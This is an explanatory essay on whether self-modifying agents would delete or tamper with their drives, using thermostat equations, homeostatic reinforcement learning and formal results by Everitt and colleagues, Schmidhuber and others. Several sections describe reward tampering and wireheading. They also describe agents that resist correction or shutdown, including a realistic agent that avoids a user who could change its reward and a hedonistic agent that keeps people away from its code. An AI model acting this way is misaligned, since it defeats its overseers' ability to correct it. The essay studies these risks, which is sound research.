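# Would self-modifying agents delete their drives instead of acting on them?

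## In what ways can an agent quiet a drive?

A drive is an internal state that pushes an agent to act until some variable reaches its target. Hunger, for example, pushes an animal to eat until its energy stores recover. Physiologists treat drives as part of homeostasis, the self-regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions within a survivable range. Walter Cannon coined the word in the twentieth century, though Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, traces the idea to Greek medicine. Engineers also build drives into artificial agents. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave a simulated agent three needs that grow with time and rewarded it for relieving them.

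An agent usually quiets a drive by satisfying it, but an agent that can modify itself has other options. If it is hungry, it could eat, which would refill its energy stores. It could also tamper with the sensor that measures those stores to make it read full, or edit out the hunger drive so that the agent no longer treats empty stores as a problem. Both changes would end the hunger but leave the stores empty.

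AI theorists care about the difference because software can, in principle, rewrite itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the worry that a highly intelligent agent might swap its goal for a trivially achievable one and then strive only to survive. A similar puzzle arises in biology, since bodies change the values they regulate towards and people take drugs that blunt an appetite.

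### The feedback loop

The simplest machine with something like a drive is a thermostat. It belongs to an old family. Billman gives the earliest documented member as a water clock by Ktesibios of Alexandria, in which a float opened a valve whenever the water level fell. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, use the thermostat to introduce their theory of how organisms control what they perceive, and they write the loop as a handful of linear equations. Two of them do most of the work:

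error = reference − perception

output = gain × error

The reference, or set point, is the target value for the controlled variable. Here it is the temperature on the dial. The perception is the sensor reading. The error signal is the difference between the two, and the gain sets how much heat each degree of error produces.

To put numbers in, assume that the sensor is accurate and that each unit of output warms the room by one degree above the outside temperature. Write G for the gain, r for the reference, p for the perception and D for the outside temperature. Then p = G(r − p) + D, and solving for p gives

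p = G/(1 + G) × r + D/(1 + G)

With a gain of 10, a target of 20 degrees and an outside temperature of 5 degrees, the room settles at p = 200/11 + 5/11, or about 18.6 degrees. The error is then about 1.36 degrees, and ten times that error gives the 13.6 degrees of heating that lifts the room from 5 to 18.6. Some error always remains because this design produces no heat when the error is zero. A higher gain shrinks the error, and at a gain of 100 the room reaches about 19.9 degrees.

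The loop regulates p, the sensor reading, which is what Powers and colleagues mean when they describe behaviour as the control of perception. The equations have no term for the comfort of anyone in the room, so there are two easy ways to remove the error without heating it. One is to add 15 degrees to the sensor reading. The heater goes off, the room cools to 5, the reading stands at 20 and the error is zero. The other is to turn the dial down to 5 instead, which also switches the heater off and brings the error to zero once the room has cooled to 5.

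Turning the dial and biasing the sensor can have the same effect on the heater. If r is the dial setting and b is the false addition to the reading, the error equals r − b − (room temperature), so r and b affect it only through their difference. But turning the dial leaves the reading true, so a frost alarm wired to the same sensor would still work, while biasing the sensor disrupts everything that depends on the reading.

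### Four edits that look alike

An agent can quiet a drive by shifting its set point, deleting the drive, corrupting the sensor, or fixing the reward signal at its maximum. These four edits are easy to confuse. When it is 5 degrees outside, several of them produce the same cold room and zero error, but their effects differ on a colder night.

| Change to the thermostat | Room, 5° outside | Error | Room, −5° outside | Error |
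|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 1.4 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Target lowered to 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Sensor reads 15 too high | 5 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Sensor stuck at 20 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Comparison removed | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Gain set to zero | 5 | 15 | −5 | 25 |

An agent deletes a drive when it edits the goal, the set point or the comparison so that the drive no longer registers a need, without changing the world. Lowering a thermostat's set point leaves the drive working, because the heater comes back on when the temperature drops below the new target. Lowering it all the way to the present temperature therefore amounts to deletion only until the room gets colder. Removing the comparison deletes the drive permanently, since the error no longer changes even if the room freezes. A corrupted sensor can have either effect, with a biased sensor acting like a shifted set point and a stuck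 one like a missing comparison.

In the bottom row, the gain is zero, so the thermostat does nothing about the cold, but the error is as large as it could be. A person on hunger strike is in roughly this position, still hungry but not eating.

Fixing the reward signal at its maximum has no row in the table, because a plain thermostat has no reward signal. A reward signal is a number that a learning agent receives and that its training or design leads it to make large. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines a drive as the distance between the body's internal state and its set point, and the reward of an outcome as the amount by which the outcome reduces that distance. In the simplest version of the formula, an animal whose energy store should be at 100 units but is at 70 has a drive of 30. A meal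 worth 20 units cuts the drive to 10, so the meal earns a reward of 20.

The drive in this model adds up how far several variables, such as glucose, body temperature and blood concentration, are from their set points. An agent that deletes its hunger removes one term from the sum and still seeks warmth and water. An agent that pins its whole reward at the maximum makes every action score the same, so it has no reason to drink rather than die of thirst. If the reward is simply the previous drive reading minus the current one, deleting the hunger also yields only a single reward of 30 and then nothing more from that source, whereas a pinned signal gives the maximum reward at every step.

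Some agents have goals that a reward number can't capture. Theorists describe these agents with a utility function, a rule that scores possible histories of the world and that the agent uses to rank its options. In a 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a reward learner is the special case whose score is just the last reward received. An agent self-modifies when it changes its own policy, goal or reward calculation. In the paper's model of goal change, each action consists of what the agent does in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent keeps its goal unchanged by choosing its current utility function again at every step.

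They illustrate this with a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score, whatever happens on the board. The companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), describes an agent that alters its reward sensor so that it always reports 1. Both agents end up with a perfect score, but the chess program changes its standard of success, while the other agent keeps its standard and falsifies the evidence that it has met it.

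Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later made this the main division of the subject in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent can tamper with the reward function, which is the rule that turns information into reward, or with the information the function receives. Metoyer's agent is a borderline case. One of its actions resets all three needs to zero without any progress on the task, which looks much like deleting hunger. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because the reward formula is unchanged and the needs start growing again on the next step.

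The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* points out that changing a trained agent's reward function is not the same as changing its ultimate goal, since training may have produced an agent that pursues something other than its reward. Editing such an agent's reward function might leave the drive untouched, at least until further training.

### What "wireheading" refers to

Most of this literature uses the word "wireheading", but not consistently. The background is a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats, which then pressed a lever to receive the stimulation. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) credits the word to a science-fiction story Larry Niven published in 1969.

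Everitt and colleagues (2016) reserve "wireheading" for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and they state that this is not a form of self-modification. The chess program therefore does not wirehead under their definition. It does under the definition used by Herd and colleagues, who apply the word to any deliberate editing of an agent's motivations or representations that makes its goals easier to attain. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the term more narrowly than either, only for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) use it to mean interference with the measuring process. They treat this as one kind of reward hacking, the wider practice of exploiting flaws in a reward.

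In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong tries to say what counts as wireheading without naming a particular component. In his example, an AI tasked with raising air pressure wireheads if it builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer, because it has manipulated a narrow channel meant to measure the goal. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible but has not wireheaded, because the pressure really has gone up. Armstrong concedes that the domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet, with no sharp point at which the wireheading stops.

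The disagreement is about words, but it can mislead, because an agent might refuse to edit its goal and still be willing to corrupt its sensor. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent in their chess example might decline to change its utility function but still alter the chess program to give high rewards. It is safest to reserve "wireheading" for raising the reward signal or its measurement without bringing about what it should track, and to use a separate term for edits of the goal.

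Herd and colleagues draw a related distinction between four ways an agent's effective goals can change. Two happen through ordinary learning. In motivation drift, the preferences themselves change, as when a person comes to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the preferences stay the same but the agent's understanding of the world changes, as when someone decides that cows count as pets and starts protecting them. The other two are deliberate. In motivation hacking, the agent edits its motivation system. In representation hacking, it changes its picture of the world so that its goals appear to be met. In their example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies simulates them to avoid the work of supporting real ones.

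For the hungry agent, motivation hacking would mean ceasing to care about food, and representation hacking would mean coming to believe that its stores are full. The two are easier to distinguish in a thermostat, where the dial and the sensor are separate parts, than in a mind. Herd and colleagues describe Buddhism as representation hacking because it advocates reinterpreting the value of events, but add that it probably crosses into motivation hacking too. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists meditation as tampering with the reward function.

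### What an agent needs before it can choose

To choose between acting on a drive and turning it down, an agent needs access to the drive's setting, some model of what the edit would do, and something that evaluates the result. A plain thermostat lacks that access because its output goes only to the heater. Adding a motor that turned down the dial whenever the room was colder than the setting still wouldn't give the thermostat a choice, because the motor would erase the drive automatically every time, and no part of the machine would weigh that response against heating.

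Animals mostly lack direct access to the parts of the brain they would need to change. Tomasik (2014) notes that no nerve runs from an animal's centres of deliberate control to the connections that store its beliefs, so an animal with a predator behind it cannot decide to believe that it is lying on a beach. Drugs and electrodes can bypass this limit from outside. Software may be able to change itself more easily. Everitt and colleagues assume in their 2016 model that an agent can make any modification to itself at any time. They reason that if even this agent could be built not to modify itself, the result would also apply to agents with fewer opportunities.

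An agent can quiet a drive with only a crude model of the edit's effects. Foresight matters for a deliberate edit, but an agent can also make one by accident and keep it. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event when it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. They leave open how much understanding an agent needs to act on such a goal. Metoyer's agents do not reason about their reset action; they learn by trial and error from what happens when they use it. Tomasik gives a cruder example, a light-seeking robot that ends up pressed against a bulb. Powers and colleagues belong to a tradition in which organisms rebuild their own control systems through a similarly blind process, called reorganization.

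The remaining factor is how the agent evaluates the change. Herd and colleagues imagine someone offering you an implant that would make every moment ecstatic, with pauses long enough for you to look after your body. With the same access and the same accurate forecast, you would refuse if you judged the offer by your present goals, because you would stop pursuing them, but accept if you judged it by the total reward you would go on to receive. Tomasik suspects that the difference depends on whether an agent scores an action with the utility function it has before the action or the one it would have afterward.

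The hungry agent is in the same position, and whether editing away its hunger is a good plan depends on the standard used to evaluate it. The plan is bad by the standard of its present hunger, since its stores would still be empty, but excellent by the standard of the signal it would receive afterwards. Another drive might also provide the standard, for example if the agent were trying to lose weight and the hunger stood in the way. Even if no part of the agent evaluates the edit, selection may still act against it, because an animal that stops eating leaves few descendants.

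## When does an agent's way of judging the future favour deletion?

An agent that scores the future by whatever goal it will have at the time does best to delete its present goal. Everitt and colleagues proved this in a 2016 paper, where they call such an agent hedonistic. Their other two results concern agents that score the future by their present goal. A realistic agent foresees how an edit would change its behaviour and makes only harmless edits. An ignorant agent overlooks that change, so it is indifferent to edits and might delete its goal by accident.

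### The model

At each time step, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent observes, including any reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy picks an action for any history, and its belief gives the probability of each percept that could follow an action.

As in the chess example, each action also sets the utility function for the next step. At every step a utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores but counts later ones for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the sum is

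total = s₁ + γ × s₂ + γ² × s₃ + …

where s₁ is the score at the first step, s₂ the score at the second, and so on. Because no score exceeds 1, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that ceiling is 10.

The utility functions score only what happens in the world, not the agent's edits to itself. A designer could add a penalty for self-modification, but some edits are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's calculations while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows those edits and no others.

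They also study a version in which the agent picks its next policy directly. For ignorant and realistic agents, the two versions are nearly equivalent because a new goal matters to these agents only through the behaviour it produces. For a hedonistic agent, a new goal also changes how it scores outcomes.

### Three ways to value an action

A value function estimates the total utility that will follow from an action. In simplified notation, the three agents use

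hedonistic: Q = E[u′(h) + γ × V(h, π)]

ignorant: Q = E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π)]

realistic: Q = E[u(h) + γ × V(h, π′)]

Here h is the history after the action and the percept that follows it. The agent's present utility function is u, and u′ is the one the action installs. Its present policy is π, and π′ is the policy it will follow after the edit. V is the value of continuing from h, calculated by the same rule, and E is an average over the possible percepts, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is.

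The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it has just installed. The ignorant and realistic agents score every future step with their current utility function. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if it will keep following its current policy, while the realistic agent expects to follow the edited policy after a modification.

Suppose a forager wants full energy stores and has a discount factor of 0.9. Under its current goal, a step of foraging scores 0.6 and a step without foraging scores 0.1. It could also replace its goal with a function that always returns 1, after which it would stop foraging. Each of the three agents expects a total of 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6 from keeping the goal, but they assign different values to deleting it.

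| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Keep the goal | Delete the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | The present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The edited one | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The realistic agent expects to stop foraging and judges the result by its present hunger, for a total of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The ignorant agent also judges by its present hunger but expects to keep foraging, so its total is again 6.

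These figures start from the first step after the edit. In the model, the agent can forage once more during the step in which it makes the edit. That raises the realistic agent's figure to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, and the other two stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by how well its actual behaviour serves its original goal. By that measure, deletion is equally bad for the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic foragers. The hedonistic agent accepts deletion because it no longer judges the future by its original goal, and the ignorant agent accepts it because its forecast is wrong.

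A hedonistic forager gains 0.4 a step from deletion, the gap between what foraging earns and a perfect score. The harder its goal is to satisfy, the more it gains by deleting that goal. A realistic forager loses 0.5 a step, the gap between foraging and neglect, so it would lose nothing by giving up its hunger if foraging made no difference to its stores. Patience doesn't change these preferences, because changing the discount factor rescales both options equally.

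### Why each result holds

The proof for the hedonistic agent (Theorem 14) starts from the fact that no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). A policy that installs the constant function at every step reaches that maximum whatever it does in the world, so no other policy can beat it. The hedonistic formula doesn't account for how the edit will change the agent's later actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result would still hold if it did. The constant function scores every history 1, so the actions the agent expects to take make no difference.

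Theorem 15, on the ignorant agent, compares two policies that differ only in the edit they make at one step. Neither the percepts nor the scores depend on the edits, and the agent predicts that its present policy will choose all its later actions, so every term in the two policies' sums is the same. The agent therefore has no reason to either delete its goal or keep it, and an arbitrary tie-break could leave it with a policy that damages its own hardware.

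In one of the small test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent has to reach a gold coin and can drink from a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves at random most of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, estimates the value of the best policy assuming the agent will be able to follow it. After the whisky, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold, so its estimate leaves out the main drawback of drinking, which is the delay caused by moving at random. This is the same error that the ignorant forager makes, although the whisky changes the agent's behaviour and not its goal.

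The proof for the realistic agent (Theorem 16) works forward one step at a time. It assumes that the agent's first policy is optimal by its original goal. The expected value of choosing a successor policy depends on how that successor would act after each possible percept. The agent's belief gives every percept some probability, so a successor that would act badly after even one of them has a lower expected value than an optimal successor. The first policy therefore selects a successor that is also optimal. The same reasoning applies to each later successor, so the agent never adopts a policy that serves the original goal worse.

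A realistic version of the chess program that could make its utility function always return 1 would therefore leave the function alone. It would predict that, after the change, it would rate every move equally and be worse at winning.

A harmless edit can still change the agent's goal. For any policy, one can write a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action matches that policy, as Everitt and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper. A realistic forager could therefore replace its hunger with the goal of following its present foraging routine. The new goal doesn't involve energy stores, but the forager would gather as much food as before, and the edit would still be worth 6 by its old standard. The theorem guarantees that the agent keeps behaving as its original goal requires, but not that it keeps the goal itself, except so far as that behaviour depends on it.

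Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is defined as performance measured by the original goal. The result is therefore more useful as a specification for designers than as a prediction about intelligent agents in general. An intelligent agent with a hedonistic value function would correctly foresee the consequences of deletion and still choose it. This possibility concerned Everitt and colleagues because so many AI systems are built around reinforcement learning.

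### After a hedonistic edit

Everitt and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for an agent that has made its utility constant. In the worse case, the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, which they regard as a very simple survival agent. In the more benign case, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

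Part of the answer must lie in what the agent could still lose. A utility function that returns 1 for every history also returns 1 for histories in which the machine is switched off, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to avoid shutdown. But if someone might restore the old goal, a hedonistic forager would score the steps after that by its restored hunger, and its expected total would fall from 10 towards 6. It would then have a reason to keep people away from its code. The chess program has the same reason, since all it still needs to do is ensure that no one changes its utility function back.

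*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, introduces the survival agent, whose only aim is to preserve its own code. They reach the idea by considering a reward learner that can give itself the maximum reward but whose code the environment can overwrite. In the special case they analyse, the agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. Once the agent has secured the maximum reward, its only remaining concern is keeping its program intact, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's.

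### What a realistic agent resists

The realistic agent keeps its original goal, which is a problem if that goal is wrong. A designer who has specified the utility function badly will want to correct it, but the agent will resist because the correction makes the future worse according to its current goal. In a simple example from a 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent initially set to collect rocks avoids the user, who could change its reward function, and keeps collecting rocks.

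Two other problems arise because the agent can remove parts of its own design. Some designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns more about what people value. If the learning works by replacing the original function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Designers also often make a learning agent explore by trying apparently inferior actions, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Those actions usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the mechanism that produces them.

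An ignorant agent is more open to correction because it plans as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore sees no loss in being corrected and no gain in preventing it. A designer might prefer such an agent for that reason, but it is just as open to edits that would ruin it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) keeps the agent's foresight and changes its goal instead. The agent knows that it will pursue a new goal once it accepts an update. The proposed method modifies the original goal to remove the agent's instrumental reasons to resist updates. If the original goal assigns no value to its own preservation, the agent then has no incentive to resist.

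### Conditions on the realistic result

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what its edits will do. Everitt and colleagues say a more applicable theory would let the agent learn this, as real agents would have to. A forager that can see a setting in its code but doesn't know the setting controls hunger could delete the drive by mistake, however committed it is to its goal.

The theorem also requires that neither beliefs nor utilities depend on the edits, which excludes environments that reward an agent for changing itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes one such environment, from a thought experiment by Orseau and Ring. The agent can obtain an extremely high reward by giving up the ability to take any action except a default one, and an agent that maximises its reward would do so.

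In a gentler version, suppose a keeper feeds any animal that has lost its hunger well enough to score 0.8 a step by the original goal. Deletion would then be worth 8 to a realistic forager, against 6 for staying hungry, so the forager would delete its hunger because it wants full stores. An agent that judges the future by its present goal therefore keeps a drive only as long as the drive is the best available means to the drive's own target.

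The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own actions can produce. A later policy might behave terribly in a situation the agent would never choose to enter. According to Everitt and colleagues, this should not affect what the agent actually does. It would matter more if someone else or an actuator failure put the agent in such a situation. The theorem also covers only edits, so a realistic agent could still tamper with its percepts.

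Perfect optimisation is also a demanding assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available value by a small amount, ε. It shows that the agent's expected loss from self-modification can grow exponentially with time, reaching ε/γ^(t−1) by step t, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

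When the forager deletes its hunger, it loses 5 in value, the difference between 6 and 1. Discounted back 38 steps, that loss is 5 × 0.9³⁸, or about 0.09. A forager that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 could therefore install a policy today that will delete its hunger 38 steps from now, even though the deletion will then destroy five-sixths of the remaining value, judged by the original goal. An agent that couldn't edit itself and stayed within the same margin of error at every step would never lose more than 0.1 from any point onwards.

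Mistakes in an agent's knowledge don't build up like this. Tětek and colleagues considered perfect optimisers with a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong belief about the environment or too steep a discount. Such an agent still does what it judges best, so it won't choose edits that look bad to it. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 a step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however often it edits itself.

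The exponential losses are a worst case, so an imperfect agent won't necessarily suffer them. But every physical agent optimises imperfectly, and the result means that near-perfect rationality can't guarantee near-perfect goal preservation. For the forager, the outcome depends on whether it re-examines the plan to delete its hunger as the date approaches. An agent that hands its future choices to an installed policy may never re-examine the plan.

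Common learning algorithms also fall short of the realistic design. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sorts them by which condition of the 2016 result they break. Model-free agents learn from experience which actions lead to reward, and don't use their current utility function to judge predicted futures. Off-policy agents such as Q-learners don't anticipate how an edit will change their later behaviour, as in the whisky example. Another risk is that an agent that has to learn its utility function will learn one that favours self-modification.

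### Proof as a test for edits

The principle of judging an edit by the present goal is older than the 2016 paper. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software, its environment and its utility function. It makes a rewrite only when it has proved that

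utility if it switches now > utility if it carries on as it is

Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that the machine should switch now also proves that waiting would be worse. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It therefore uses the realistic agent's standard but also requires proof.

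In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a hungry agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. Avoiding hunger is part of the agent's permanent goal. It doesn't have time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it will go hungry tonight unless it leaves now, so it rewrites its policy to include the trip. The edit changes how the agent gets food but leaves its aversion to hunger in place.

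He also gives a case in which the machine would delete almost everything except its goal. If an environment gives the most reward for repeating one pleasurable action as quickly as possible forever, the machine may erase most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. This serves its present goal, because thinking would only slow it down. A machine that judges changes by its present goal can therefore still reduce itself to something very simple, if a very simple machine can collect the reward.

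In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed utility functions that would keep an agent from self-delusion, meaning faking its own observations, and asked whether the agent might rewrite such a function so that it could fake them. He proves by contradiction, in Proposition 4, that it would not. The agent's policy already chooses the best combination of action and next policy for every history. If some other policy were strictly better, it would have to be better after at least one later observation, but the original policy would already have chosen the best option after that observation too.

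Hibbard assumed that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proposition depends heavily on the second assumption. Everitt and colleagues observe that it holds even for ignorant agents, which are indifferent to edits and would keep their goals only because of the tie-breaking rule. Theorem 16 drops that rule. A realistic agent can break ties in any way, because every edit that ties for best is harmless. Schmidhuber partly anticipated this relaxation with a variant of his machine that accepts any rewrite it can prove harmless.

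*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) groups the work of Schmidhuber, Orseau and Ring, Hibbard, and Everitt and colleagues as a single solution, in which the agent simulates the outcomes of its plans and scores those outcomes by its current or initial reward function. The same principle underlies Stephen Omohundro's informal 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals.

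A Gödel machine edits itself only when it can prove that the edit will help. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove, so the machine has to pass over some edits that would help. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, examined agents with a similar design and found that it is difficult to choose rules for how they should reason about their own successors. Some rules may allow obviously bad edits, while others may be too weak to approve obviously good ones.

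Whether a proof is a good reason to make an edit also depends on what it proves. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers a machine that makes an edit whenever it can prove an immediate gain in utility. Such an agent might allow itself more complicated models because they fit its present data better. Each expansion could raise its utility immediately, but together they could leave it with so many possible models that it couldn't reliably pick a good one from any finite amount of data. Schmidhuber's rule avoids this problem in principle because it compares total expected utility over the machine's remaining life, but proofs about a whole lifetime are much harder to find.

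Engineers who build self-modifying systems have mostly stopped trying to prove that changes are beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes, and they test each change instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which runs on a fixed language model and can edit its own Python code. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work and can still edit code go into an archive, from which the system picks parents for the next round, favouring high scorers with few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

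The agents in this experiment can rewrite their tools and working methods but not the process that maintains the archive and selects parents, so they can't raise their own scores by changing the rule for survival. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine among several related systems. It guides selection by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. In that system, an edit that made an agent content with failing code would count against the agent even if its own value function were hedonistic.

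## Does it matter whether a drive punishes or rewards?

Whether a drive punishes or rewards matters to an agent that scores the future by the signal it will have after an edit. Such an agent erases a drive only if having no signal scores better than pursuing the drive's target. It therefore does better to keep or strengthen a drive that mostly produces positive scores, and to erase one that mostly produces negative scores.

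### Where the scale puts zero

The hedonistic forager deleted its goal by installing a function that always returns 1. It could also remove its hunger without replacing it, so that every later step adds 0 to its total. When each step is scored from 0 to 1, foraging totals 6 and removing hunger totals 0, so the forager would not choose to remove its hunger this way. It would still prefer the function that always returns 1, which totals 10.

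If we subtract 1 from every score, a step of foraging scores −0.4 instead of 0.6, and the total over all steps is −4. Each step after the drive is deleted still adds 0, because a deleted drive produces no score to subtract from. The forager now does better by deleting its hunger, even though its world and its ability to find food haven't changed.

| Option | Scores from 0 to 1 | Scores from −1 to 0 |
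|---|---|---|
| Keep the hunger and forage | 6 | −4 |
| Keep the hunger and neglect foraging | 1 | −9 |
| Silence the hunger | 0 | 0 |
| Fix the signal at the top of the scale | 10 | 0 |

On the lower scale, the highest score is 0, so inflating the signal to its maximum is the same as silencing it. The proof by Everitt and colleagues depends only on the highest available score, so on this scale their hedonistic agent would modify itself so that its score is always 0.

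The subtraction doesn't change the forager's choice between foraging and neglect. After discounting, it lowers the value of both by 10, so foraging stays 5 ahead. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for tasks that never end: adding a constant c to every reward changes every discounted value by c/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same. The subtraction doesn't lower the value of silence, which therefore goes from 6 behind foraging to 4 ahead.

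The forager prefers to silence its hunger once the subtraction exceeds 0.6, its average score. Naik and colleagues recommend subtracting this average from an agent's rewards because it speeds up learning. After this subtraction, the forager would value foraging at 0 and have no preference between keeping its hunger and silencing it. If the subtraction also applied to the silent steps, they would score −0.6 each and the forager would again prefer to keep its hunger, by a margin of 6.

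The same problem arises in tasks that can end, and programmers have run into it when training agents to imitate experts. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that the training programs implicitly score the state after a task ends as 0. Positive rewards then encourage an agent to prolong the task, and negative rewards encourage it to finish as soon as possible. *DERAIL* (2020) has two tests for this bias. In both, an agent can either move back and forth between two states or leave early. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so a program biased towards leaving early does badly on the first and well on the second.

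*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a separate reward for the state after an episode ends and counting it for every later step. For the forager on the lower scale, the equivalent would be to score silence at −1 a step, or −10 in total. Foraging, at −4, would then be better by 6, the original margin.

A forager that scores the future by its present goal doesn't need this correction, because foraging scores 5 higher than neglect on either scale. The position of zero matters only when the forager scores the future by the edited signal.

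For an agent of that kind, a drive that only punishes can never be better than no drive. Even if the forager met its needs so well that it lost only 0.01 a step, it would gain 0.1 in total by erasing its hunger. Experiments on thirst have begun to address whether hunger and thirst punish animals in this way.

### When the reward is relief

Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which the reward is the fall in the drive, has rewards of both signs, because an outcome that increases the drive earns a negative one. The full drive function is

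D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h₁ is the level of one bodily variable, such as glucose, and h₁* is its set point. The exponents n and m determine how heavily large deviations count and how different needs interact. With both at 1, the formula reduces to a simple sum of distances.

Suppose an animal's glucose is at 40 and its set point is 100, so its drive is 60. Three 20-unit meals each give a reward of 20, for a total of 60. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the total is 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2.

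Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising discounted reward is equivalent to minimising discounted deviations from the set point. Each drive reading between the first and the last enters the total twice, once as the end of a step and once, after further discounting, as the start of the next. Collecting the terms for a path that ends at the set point gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γ × D₂ + γ² × D₃ + …)

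where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁ is the drive after one step. For the three meals, this is 60 − 0.1 × (40 + 0.9 × 20) = 54.2. The animal can't change its starting drive, so it can earn more only by bringing the later readings down.

The equivalence fails without discounting. If γ is 1, the second term disappears and the total depends only on the animal's starting and final states. An animal that came close to starving before it ate would score as well as one that ate immediately. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that reward seeking keeps animals' bodies stable only if they discount future rewards.

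The equation also limits relief. A drive can't fall below zero, so the animal can't earn more than the 60 it starts with, no matter how it eats. Metoyer proved that the same limit applies to an agent that can reset its needs directly.

### Moving the set point or deleting the drive

Keramati and Gutkin kept the set point fixed. They mention an adaptive set point only as future work, which they think could help explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. The edits below therefore extend their model and are not among its findings.

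If the animal moves its glucose set point from 100 to 40, its drive drops from 60 to 0 and it immediately gets a reward of 60. Deleting the glucose term from the drive function gives the same reward. Either edit is worth 5.8 more than the meals because none of the relief is delayed, and no behaviour could be worth more than these edits.

The agent gets this reward of 60 only if it measures the drive against the old set point before the edit and the new one afterwards. If it uses the same set point both times, it gets no reward for the edit, because the drive stays at 60 under the old set point and at 0 under the new one.

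Without the payment, a hungry animal would keep its hunger, since the meals are worth 54.2 and silencing the drive is worth 0. A well-fed animal would silence it, because it is already at its set point and can only make up later losses. Suppose its glucose repeatedly falls by 5 in one step and recovers by 5 in the next. Its discounted rewards are −5 + 4.5 − 4.05 + …, or about −2.6 in total, which is worse than 0.

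As with the thermostat, a shifted set point soon produces error again. If the animal burns 5 units of glucose a step, two steps after the edit its glucose is down to 30 and its drive is back up to 10. It will start looking for food and try to keep its glucose at about 40. If it has deleted the drive instead, the drive stays at 0 while its glucose falls, and it runs out of glucose after eight steps without food.

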